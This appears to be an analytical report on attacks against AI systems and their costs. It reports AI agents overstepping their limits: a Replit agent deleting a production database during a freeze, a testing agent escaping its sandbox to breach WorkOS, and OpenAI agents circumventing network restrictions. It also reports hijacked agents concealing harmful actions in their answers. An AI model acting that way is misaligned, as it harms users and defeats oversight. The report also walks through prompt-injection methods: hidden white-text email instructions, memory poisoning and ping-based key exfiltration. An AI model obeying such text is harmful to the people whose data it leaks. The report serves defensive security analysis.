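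The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered it. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
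3. Copilot follows the instructions and collects company data from outside that email.
4. Copilot's answer causes a request to an outside address, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had controls against this. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the vulnerability, describes how the attack evaded both a classifier meant to catch injected prompts and a feature that removes links. The system lacked a firmer barrier between an outsider's email and the company's private data, one that would hold even when the filters missed something.

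EchoLeak became known as a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, points out that the employee still had to use Copilot. That requirement offers little protection, because the company bought Copilot for employees to use.

The researchers told Microsoft about the vulnerability in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5.

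Nobody has documented any harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Microsoft reported no known exploitation, and Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstration, although the case study's title calls it a real-world exploit. Under Bieringer and colleagues' definitions, it was a vulnerability, not an AI security incident.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a stronger statement from Microsoft, that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. Its customers might have had trouble checking. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's research agent, the agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the theft could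 therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. A victim of such an attack would depend on the provider to notice it and tell them.

The same method works outside email. Help Net Security describes a case in which someone hid instructions in an issue, a kind of bug report, on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent connected to GitHub read the issue, followed the instructions and leaked data from private code repositories.

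### Model inversion

In a model inversion attack, someone infers or reconstructs sensitive training data by studying a model's answers. If a hospital trained a model on patient records, an outsider might send the model a long series of carefully chosen questions and piece together details about a patient. IBM notes that the attacker needs no direct access to the training data.

When someone tricks a chatbot into reading out a document, the company can fix the leak by changing the permissions on the file. A model that has absorbed personal data during training has no such file to lock, so the main control has to come earlier, by removing sensitive records before training or by using training methods that limit how much the model retains about any one person. Limits on the number of questions, and less detailed answers, slow attempts to extract the data.

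Model inversion is probably the hardest of these attacks to detect, because each question may look like ordinary use. A company might find out only if the reconstructed data turns up somewhere, or if it attacks its own model as a test. Security Management reports that more than three quarters of the breached organisations in IBM's 2025 study said they did no adversarial testing of their AI models.

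IBM's 2026 study lists inversion as a type of AI incident, so some organisations believe it has happened to them. Some may be using the term loosely, for any case where a chatbot revealed something confidential.

### How much do missing access controls explain?

Nearly all the organisations with an AI breach in IBM's studies lacked proper AI access controls, meaning rules about which people and programs may use a model, its data and its tools. The share was 97% in 2025, according to Security Management, and 92% in 2026, according to IBM. That works out to about 2 of 78 affected organisations with proper controls in 2025 and about 10 of 126 in 2026. The five-point improvement is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

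We can't conclude from the 92% alone that missing controls cause AI breaches. We also need to know at least what share of unaffected organisations lacked proper controls. If that share were also 92%, organisations with and without proper controls would have had breaches at the same rate.

IBM's 2026 study gives a partial comparison. Only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, and 92% of those that had an AI breach lacked "proper" controls. If the 40% is a share of all 602 organisations, and both figures refer to the same controls, we can estimate the breach rate with and without them. About 241 organisations had controls, and 10 of those (4%) had an AI breach, compared with 116 (32%) of the roughly 361 without controls. On the same assumptions, about half of the unaffected organisations lacked controls, compared with 92% of the affected ones.

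That would be a very strong association, but it depends on the second assumption. An organisation can have some access controls without having proper ones. If only 10% of all the organisations had controls that IBM would call proper, 89% of the unaffected organisations would have lacked them too, and the breach rates would be 17% with proper controls and 21% without. The published figures are consistent with both the strong association and this much weaker one.

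The comparison has other problems, which bias it in different directions. Organisations that neglect access controls probably neglect other precautions, and some of their breaches would have happened even with access controls. As with Kroll's maturity ratings, organisations that have just had a breach may also judge their own controls more harshly. On the other hand, the 602 organisations may include some that run no AI. These have no AI access controls and no AI to breach, so counting them as organisations without controls would make missing controls look safer than they are.

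Access controls very probably help, because they limit what an intruder can reach by almost every route described above. That is a stronger reason to think so than the 92% figure.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, and used one of Binance's own AI tools in the attack. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the initial incident report Binance published on 3 November.

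The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer who worked on its wallet infrastructure was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. The attackers had advertised the malicious version so that it appeared above the real one in search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew what the engineer did and who his colleagues were.

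In September the attackers offered a different engineer a fake job. After two rounds of interviews, he downloaded code for a test assignment onto his work computer, and Binance's security software did not detect the malware in it. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers, one of which belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June. They found a token on the June target's computer, a stored credential that let its holder deploy new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they deployed a malicious program from the other of these two computers and reached the service that signs Binance's transactions.

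Binance discovered the attack through an internal alert about large transfers. The Straits Times reports that the attackers removed 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in one four-minute period, and that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

People disagree about AI's role in the Binance theft. The day after it, before Binance published its report, two analysts told The National that they saw no evidence of AI in the attack (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance then listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. These statements are compatible if the analysts meant the attackers' own AI.

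Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI and the attacker used it. He says the rest was a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which "required a model."

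The published facts do not show whether the attackers needed the tool. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it to take over the computers. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, one infected laptop was enough to control the others, and the attack may have depended on the tool. If it only answered questions about internal systems, the attackers could probably have found the same information without it, but more slowly. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool. That may mean the tool had a weakness, but a careful company would rebuild anything these attackers had touched.

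Critics of Binance have mostly focused on ordinary security. Binance called the malware "zero-day", a term for flaws that defenders have had no time to fix. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, rejected the label and said that two employees had simply been persuaded to run malware that Binance's protection missed. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra called for controls on employees' permissions and on what they can download and run on a company laptop. Help Net Security quotes both. Segal advises running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards.

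On the evidence so far, this looks like a conventional theft in which an AI tool helped with one step. It would probably still count as an AI security incident under Bieringer and colleagues' definition, because the attackers compromised an AI system and an enormous loss of property followed. A database that recorded it that way would include $6.34 billion of AI-related losses from this one case, however little the tool contributed.

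### The Replit database deletion

An AI agent can also destroy data with no attacker involved. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, which stores the data an application's real users depend on. Kumar and colleagues write that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and that the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. They count it as real data loss, and it is one of 92 failures in their catalogue that no adversary triggered.

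The instructions were only text, so the agent could still delete the database. If the agent's account had been read-only during the freeze, the deletion would have failed no matter how the model interpreted its instructions. Giving the agent a copy of the database to work on would also have protected the original, as would requiring a person to approve any irreversible command.

A company quickly notices when its production database is missing, because its application stops working, but finding out why takes longer. Under Bieringer and colleagues' definition, the Replit deletion is not an AI security incident, since nobody attacked the agent. But hidden text in a file could lead an agent with the same permissions to delete a database, and the damage would look identical. An investigator would need a record of what the agent had read before it acted to tell the two apart.

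## How do they differ from conventional software breaches?

Attacks on AI systems differ from conventional breaches more in what the victim can do afterwards than in how the intruder gets in. Victims often find it harder to work out what happened, and one weakness, prompt injection, has no complete fix. Most of the other differences are matters of degree, and organisations can deal with them by extending their existing security practices.

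### Two thefts from an insurer

A European insurer uses an AI assistant to process claims. The assistant reads incoming emails, opens customers' files in the claims database, and sends documents to garages and assessors. It has its own account in the database and runs on a model that the insurer rents from a provider.

One evening a repair estimate arrives by email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch customer files and send them to an outside "auditor". Following the instruction, the assistant uses its own valid account to fetch 4,000 files overnight and sends them out. The insurer learns of the theft 40 days later, when customers complain about callers who know the details of their claims. By then the log of what the assistant read and wrote that night no longer exists, because the insurer keeps conversation logs for only 30 days.

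Now suppose a thief takes the same 4,000 files through the insurer's website. The customer portal has a search box for claim numbers, and the website copies the visitor's text directly into a database command. The thief types some SQL, the language of these commands, and the database returns other people's files. Attackers have used this technique, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. The insurer again takes 40 days to discover the theft, but it keeps its web and database logs for a year.

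| Stage | Hidden instruction in an email | Flaw in the website |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The assistant's account opens customer files, as it does every day. | The web log contains SQL, which no customer would type. |
| Containment | Suspend the assistant, then find the email and anything the assistant saved from it. | Take the search box offline. |
| Evidence | The conversation log is gone. The database log and the email archive remain. | The web log contains the thief's command. |
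| Repair | Limit what the assistant can open and send. Another attack may still fool the model. | Rewrite the code behind the search box. The flaw is gone. |
| Notice to others | Work out which of the files the assistant opened that day were part of the theft. | Run the thief's command on a backup and read off the 4,000 names. |

### Detection

The assistant used the right account to open the kind of file it is supposed to open, so it broke no access rule. The best remaining clue is volume. If the assistant opens 1,500 files on a normal day, 5,500 in one day should set off an alarm. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that WorkOS, an American software company, caught an intruder this way on 30 October 2026. The company noticed an unusually high number of queries on the day someone copied its customer records in bulk, five days after the first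 unauthorised access.

A slower theft would not set off that alarm. If the instruction had been to send 100 files a night, the assistant would have sent the same 4,000 files in 40 nights, and its daily count would have risen by only 7%.

This problem is older than AI, since a thief with an employee's password also looks authorised, and so does a dishonest employee. In The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026), Edgars Nemse, who runs a foundation that builds dispute resolution for AI agents, says that an attacker who gets the right text in front of an agent may get as far as one who has the owner's password. Security teams already look for stolen accounts by watching for unusual behaviour, and they can watch an assistant's account the same way.

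They can't rely on the assistant to report the problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The competition gave attackers more information than they would normally have, so these rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. But the results do show that if a claims handler asked an insurer's hijacked assistant about its night's work, it might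 list only routine claims.

Accidents are also harder to detect when the AI system has valid access. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a file but sent the whole file, including production passwords, to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. NordLayer, the security company that found the leak, sells monitoring tools, so it has a reason to publicise such cases.

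### Containment

The insurer can take a search box offline in minutes, and customers can phone instead. It can suspend the assistant just as quickly, but then people have to process the claims. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes manual fallback, quarantine and coordination with the vendor in its requirements for incident response. A company that has reassigned its claims handlers may find manual fallback difficult.

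Suspending the assistant may not remove the attacker's instruction either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. If the insurer's assistant has saved the hidden text to its memory, the instruction will return when the assistant is restarted. A malicious memory is an ordinary sentence, whereas conventional intruders usually leave behind programs, which security software can look for.

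The agent may have done other things that night, such as changing claims or writing to customers. *AIR* (2026), which proposes an incident response system for agents, argues that side effects accumulate across an agent's steps and tools and make recovery harder. The same is true of a human intruder who spends a night in the claims system, and in both cases the insurer has to check every change the account made.

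Some containment is up to the provider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the company running the system disable applications and cut compromised connections, while the provider can revoke access, restrict what agents can do or go back to an earlier version of the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, expects AI incident response to copy much of what cyber insurers do now, such as running a hotline with lawyers and investigators on call. It considers the technical side of stopping an AI incident new and immature.

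### Evidence

The missing conversation log is the most obvious difference between the two thefts, but it is the least fundamental because it resulted from the insurer's choice to delete the log after 30 days. If the insurer had kept it for 60 days, it could have read the hidden instruction and the assistant's response. It would have had the same trouble with the SQL injection if it had deleted its web logs after 30 days.

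An AI system produces more evidence that nobody keeps by default than conventional software does. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated context, meaning the text in front of the model when it acted, may exist only while the agent is running. A retention period can't preserve this context if the system never recorded it. The researchers also warn that the six months for which EU law requires some logs to be kept may be too short if an attacker compromises the system gradually. Investigators of conventional attacks also lose evidence when malware runs only in a computer's working memory, because it disappears when the computer is switched off.

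Even with complete logs, tracing how an attack got in can take a lot of work. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating an AI research assistant that produced a false report. The agent's log recorded its plan and the web pages it visited. From this the analyst could conclude that someone had poisoned the agent's document collection, but not which piece of code had let the bad document in. The program had 1,895 places where outside content could enter, and the analyst could use the log to rule out only 377. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

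That work can identify the poisoned file among hundreds when investigators know only that something in the collection is poisoned. Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the entry point in all eight incidents they tested and cut the amount of code to inspect by 64% to 94%. It covers agents whose code fixes the order of the steps, but not agents that choose their own next step, and the insurer's assistant may well be the second kind.

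Investigators can also be right without having evidence. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models logs from a simulated banking agent that cited its sources with labels such as "in-3". They asked the models which record each label referred to, at first without the table that links labels to records. In 28 cases, the question could not be settled without the table. One of the models, Claude Sonnet, gave a definite answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct guesses. The insurer could likewise find the email in its archive and rightly suspect it, but have nothing that connects it to the 4,000 files.

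#### What the provider holds

Some evidence never reaches the insurer. The provider may have its own copy of the requests, and Dziemian and colleagues note that leading providers typically don't show customers a model's raw reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers each keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually lack these records because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

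Sometimes the leak happens at the provider. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and login details planted as bait. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties opened the addresses and used the logins, and that Dragos found evidence that some providers had been compromised. As with ShadowLeak, the customer's own logs would probably contain no trace of the leak.

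Companies that rent their email or payroll software depend on a supplier's records in the same way. They usually address this with a contract clause specifying which records the supplier must keep and how quickly it must hand them over. The insurer needs the same clause for its model.

### Can investigators repeat the incident?

Conventional breaches can be easier to reproduce than attacks on AI assistants. Suppose a thief steals 4,000 files from an insurer with a SQL command. Running that command on a backup from the day of the theft returns the same files every time. If the thief instead got the files by emailing hidden text to the insurer's AI assistant, the assistant may not act on that text when given the same email again.

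Suppose the instruction works on one try in 50. An investigator who tests the email 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it work, and might wrongly clear it. Repairs are hard to test for the same reason. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 2%, the insurer needs 149 tests in a row without a success, and about 1,500 to be as confident that it is below 0.2%.

Part of this variation comes from using models hosted by a provider. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and because the provider processes many customers' requests together. A model running alone on a company's own machine with a fixed random seed gives exactly the same answer to the same input each time.

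The software around the model can vary as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of an agent's environment at 24 points, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. The test involved no model, only tools that failed at random. Nine of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original when the failure rate was 5%, and 20 did when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream. When they included it, all 24 copies matched.

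They argue more broadly that reading a transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that was merely present. Before blaming the email, the insurer should rerun that night with and without it and compare the results. This is sound in principle, but the results can be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues had one incident suitable for such a test. It did not recur in two runs with the suspected text or in two runs without it, so they could not tell whether the text had caused it.

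Conventional software has intermittent faults too, often because of timing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to "flaky" tests, which pass or fail without any change to the program. Programmers treat a flaky test as a defect to track down, but variation is part of how a language model normally works.

### Repair

The most direct comparison of the two flaws is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection can be cured with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

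A language model can't strictly separate instructions from data because it receives both, such as an insurer's instructions and a stranger's email, as one stream of text. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the email as data and training the model to ignore instructions inside it. But they can't guarantee that the model will ignore them, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

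He recommends limiting the damage instead, and passes on a simple rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. While reading a claimant's email, the insurer's assistant could then open only that claimant's file, so the hidden instruction would have exposed at most one file, not 4,000. However, the assistant could no longer compare the claim with other customers' claims to look for fraud.

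Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July 2026 in which attackers beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against the best model from another company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

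These results do not show that prompt injection has been patched. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, even if the scenarios represent real attacks well. At a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, an attacker who made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 companies would still get through at about 20. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Progress since then has made the risk much smaller for companies that use the most resistant models, but nobody can yet certify that it is gone.

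The closest conventional counterpart is probably phishing. No patch can stop employees from being deceived either, so companies train them, limit their permissions and assume that someone will eventually click a malicious link. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. One difference is that thousands of companies can run the same model, so a trick that works at one may work at the others. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

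### Notice to others

The insurer knows exactly whom to warn after the SQL injection, but not after the hidden instruction. In the second case, its database log lists 5,500 files that the assistant opened that day, but doesn't show which 1,500 were opened for legitimate work. The insurer should be able to rule out many of those 1,500 by matching files to the emails and claims it received that day. If it can't finish in time, it has to choose between warning some customers needlessly and leaving some victims without a warning.

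It should also tell the provider, because the same email might work on other customers. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to trace where in the supply chain a vulnerability came from, for this purpose. Software makers already warn customers about flaws in their products, so this too applies an existing duty to a new supplier.

Customers suffer in both thefts, but an agent can also harm people with no connection to the company running it. The WorkOS intruder was an AI agent for security testing, and a researcher later came forward to say it had accidentally escaped from an isolated test environment. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) lists the openings it used: an old internal application reachable from the internet, an easily guessed development credential and a lack of proper limits on repeated requests.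 Agents run by OpenAI, Google and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems, The National reports, and in an Australian case nobody noticed for months.

For WorkOS, this was a conventional breach with conventional remedies. The researcher's side is harder to classify because nobody had attacked the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reporting outside AI assumes that the operator of the attacked system is the injured party. In this case, the operator caused the injury. Security teams have some experience with systems that harm strangers, such as hijacked web servers that send spam, but an attacker is responsible for those incidents, whereas an escape with no attacker belongs in safety reporting.

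### Does the CVE system fit?

A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw and check whether they have fixed it. This works well for flaws in the software around a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an example in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Hidden text in a file could make the agent put a secret key into the address it pinged, and the attacker could then read the key from the resulting network request. This was a specific mistake in one product, and Anthropic could correct it.

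Many flaws in AI software also occur in conventional software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software connected with language models. In the 100 it analysed most closely, the common weaknesses were familiar, such as ways to inject commands into a program and missing login checks, and it found no weakness specific to language models. At a government meeting on software supply chains, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants said that systems based on language models are still software, and that anyone who analyses them as AI misses most of the problem.

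The advisories are a biased sample, though. Maintainers mostly publish an advisory when their code needs fixing, and they describe the problem using a standard list of software weaknesses. A model's general tendency to follow stray instructions is much less likely to appear in advisories, however common it is.

The CVE system is a poor fit for language models' tendency to mistake data for instructions. A single CVE number for that flaw would cover every such model and give no guidance on what to do. Assigning a separate number to each successful attack would never end, because attackers can rephrase the text in countless ways. There is also no clear point at which the flaw is fixed if an update only lowers the attack success rate from 5% to 2%. The provider may also update a rented model, so a report would have to specify the version and how the customer had set it up.

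Shared warnings about attacks have the same limitation. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI needs new kinds of indicators of compromise, the signs of an attack that defenders share with each other. The insurer could usefully share the address that received its files, but the wording of the hidden text would be less useful because an attacker can change it in the next email.

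Bieringer and colleagues consider AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from ordinary ones, and propose a separate labelling scheme, governed by a body like those that assign CVE numbers. They leave open whether the two systems should later be joined. Joining them seems sensible, because one attack often uses both kinds of weakness and an investigator should not have to search two catalogues. EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, began with a prompt injection but got an ordinary CVE number, which worked because Microsoft had one product to patch.

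### The case against a separate category

Nearly everything above could be described as ordinary security under a new name, and considerable evidence supports this view. IBM attributes many of the AI breaches in its study to familiar weaknesses in the breached companies' wider environments rather than to flaws in a particular model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 finding that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on models, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable.

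*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats the programs that run on it. An operating system checks each request against a policy and refuses any that violate it, so it can stay secure even when a program is malicious. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them violated the established principle of controlling where sensitive information can flow.

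The programme is persuasive in the insurer's case. If a check outside the model allows a customer's file to go only to addresses already registered for that claim, the theft fails no matter what the email contains or how easily the model can be fooled. The insurer doesn't need a theory of prompt injection or 1,500 tests. A separate category might even do harm if it led the company to buy a filter for malicious prompts and leave the assistant's permissions unchanged.

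The evidence about attackers' preferences is weaker than it looks. It concerns elaborate attacks optimised against a particular model, whereas hiding a sentence in white text takes almost no effort and no technical skill. The studies also predate the wide use of agents with access to email and company accounts. IBM's data is more recent, but it shows how attackers get in now, when many companies still have other weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

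Supporters of the untrusted-component approach acknowledge that it has gaps. Somebody has to turn "don't share sensitive data" into rules that a program can enforce, for tasks that users describe in everyday language and change as they go. Tracking information is also difficult because a model mixes everything it reads. To be safe, the system must treat each answer as containing the most sensitive thing the model has read, and before long it treats everything as secret. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that deciding where to put the checks is harder when the same component reads untrusted text and chooses the actions.

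Checks can also fail. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI had applied the principles incompletely, since the shared service could make connections that the agents could not. That is true, but almost any containment failure could be explained this way afterwards.

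The most serious gap concerns actions the system is supposed to take. A rule about outgoing files would not stop hidden text that causes the assistant to approve a false claim for €3,000. The assistant is meant to approve claims, the amount is normal, and the money goes to the registered claimant. A permission check cannot tell a wrongful approval from a rightful one without assessing the claim, which is what the insurer bought the model to do. The insurer could require a person to approve every payment, but it would then lose much of the assistant's benefit.

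### What belongs in a category of its own

Attacks that work through the model's own behaviour (prompt injection, poisoned training data and model inversion) justify a separate risk category. In these cases the weakness is in what the model has learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Models mix instructions with data, their weaknesses can't be completely patched, and their behaviour isn't repeatable. Defending them therefore requires methods that ordinary vulnerability management doesn't include. An insurer that uses an AI assistant, for example, has to measure how often attacks succeed over many trials and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. It also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each task, and may conclude that the assistant should not approve payments at all.

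The other differences require extending existing practice. The team that already watches for stolen accounts can also handle access that looks authorised. Because evidence may vanish or sit with the provider, organisations need better logging and contracts. Conventional intrusions can also unfold over many steps, as the Binance theft did over months, but investigators of agents may find that each step was permitted. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes security as a property of an agent's behaviour over time. This fits the insurer's case, where the assistant was allowed to open each file and to send documents, and only the sequence was a theft. Monitoring tools therefore have to judge sequences as well as single actions. When an incident harms outsiders, more people have to be notified.

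The category of AI security incidents should stay narrow. Leaving a cloud folder of training data open to the public is an ordinary misconfiguration, even though the data was meant for a model. The theft from the insurer should be classified as both a prompt injection and a data breach made possible by excessive permissions. One team should handle both because they involve the same database log, customers and deadline.

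## What do they cost, and who bears the loss?

In IBM's 2026 study, the most expensive attacks on AI systems cost their victims about $6 million each, roughly a fifth more than the average data breach. The difference may be due to chance, because few organisations in the study had any one type of attack. Victims can pass part of the cost to an insurer and probably less to their AI supplier. The victims' customers also bear some of the harm, which the estimates don't include.

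### The published estimates

IBM puts the average cost at $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Baker Donelson also lists data poisoning and cloud misconfigurations among the costliest AI incidents, so even unsophisticated incidents can be expensive.

IBM also reports an average cost of $6 million for AI-enabled attacks, such as deepfakes, which is easy to confuse with the figures for attacks on AI. Alston & Bird (2026) says AI-enabled attacks cost $1 million more than traditional malicious ones, but IBM (2026) compares them with all breaches, including accidents, in its press release.

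Shadow AI incidents cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million in 2025. Most of that rise isn't specific to shadow AI. The average cost of all breaches rose by 12%, and the same increase would have taken the shadow AI figure to $5.19 million.

Kroll found that 27% of organisations had costs above $1 million from AI-related security incidents. If that is a share of everyone surveyed, about 36% of those that had an incident had costs that high, and the other 64% had lower costs or didn't know. The typical victim in Kroll's survey therefore probably lost much less than IBM's averages suggest. The results are compatible because Kroll also counts incidents that never became data breaches, and a few very expensive cases can pull an average far above the typical cost. A $1 million loss is 2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies Kroll surveyed, but 0.02% for a company with revenue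 of $5 billion.

### What Ponemon counts

IBM's averages don't come from company accounts. As IBM explained in its 2025 report, interviewees place each type of cost on a number line and separately estimate indirect costs and lost opportunities. Ponemon then adds up the costs of four activities:

- detection and escalation, such as forensic investigators, audits and crisis management
- notification of regulators and the people affected
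- response after the breach, including help desks, credit monitoring, discounts, lawyers and fines
- lost business, from downtime, departing customers and a damaged reputation

Detection and lost business make up 63% of the average cost of a data breach, or about $3.18 million according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The value of lost customers is extrapolated, which IBM warns may introduce bias.

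The published list has no entry for stolen money. If a hijacked assistant pays a false invoice, the cost of investigating it belongs in the estimate, but the payment itself may not. Retraining a poisoned model isn't on the list either. Because Ponemon leaves out very large breaches, its averages are a poor guide to the worst cases.

### Why the average for one type of attack is uncertain

About 126 organisations in the 2026 study had a breach of their own AI. IBM's public summaries don't include the number that had a model inversion, but suppose it was 15. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million. If American organisations made up 11% of the sample, as they did in 2025, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. We would expect one or two of the 15 organisations to be American. If four were, the average for the 15 would be about $6.1 million, even if model inversion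 cost no more than any other breach.

IBM also singles out the most expensive types, which makes a high figure more likely. Suppose there are eight types of AI incident with 15 organisations each, all with the same true average cost, and individual costs have a standard deviation of $3 million. Chance alone would typically put the most expensive type about $1.1 million above the average, which is the gap IBM reports for model inversion.

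These attacks may still cost more, because they are hard to detect and slow detection goes with higher costs. SecureWorld reports an average of $4.32 million for breaches contained within 200 days and $5.65 million for those that took longer. But a company budgeting for a prompt injection should read $5.89 million as "several million dollars" and ignore how it differs from the figure for model inversion.

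The shadow AI figure is more reliable because it covers about 259 organisations. The overall average includes these organisations, so it is better to compare them with the rest. If the breach that Ponemon costed in each case was the shadow AI incident, the other organisations averaged about $4.7 million, or $0.7 million less. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, though organisations that lose track of their staff's tools may be careless in other ways that make a breach expensive.

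### Disruption and lost data

Organisations in IBM's study reported that shadow AI incidents led to data loss in 49% of cases, operational disruption in 42%, reputational damage in 35% and regulatory fines in 21% (Few-Wiegratz, 2026, *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026*). One incident could have several of these effects.

Security Management reports that 17% of organisations with incidents involving approved AI in the 2025 study suffered reputational damage. Another figure, the 31% that reported operational disruption, is surprisingly low, because 86% of all breached organisations in the same study said their breach had disrupted operations. Incidents involving approved AI may be less disruptive, but it is more likely that one question was about the AI incident and the other about the whole breach.

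Shadow AI incidents exposed valuable data more often than breaches overall did. In 2025, 65% of them involved customers' personal data and 40% involved intellectual property, compared with 53% and 33% of all breaches. This is probably because employees tend to give an AI tool whatever they are working on.

### Recovering money from the supplier

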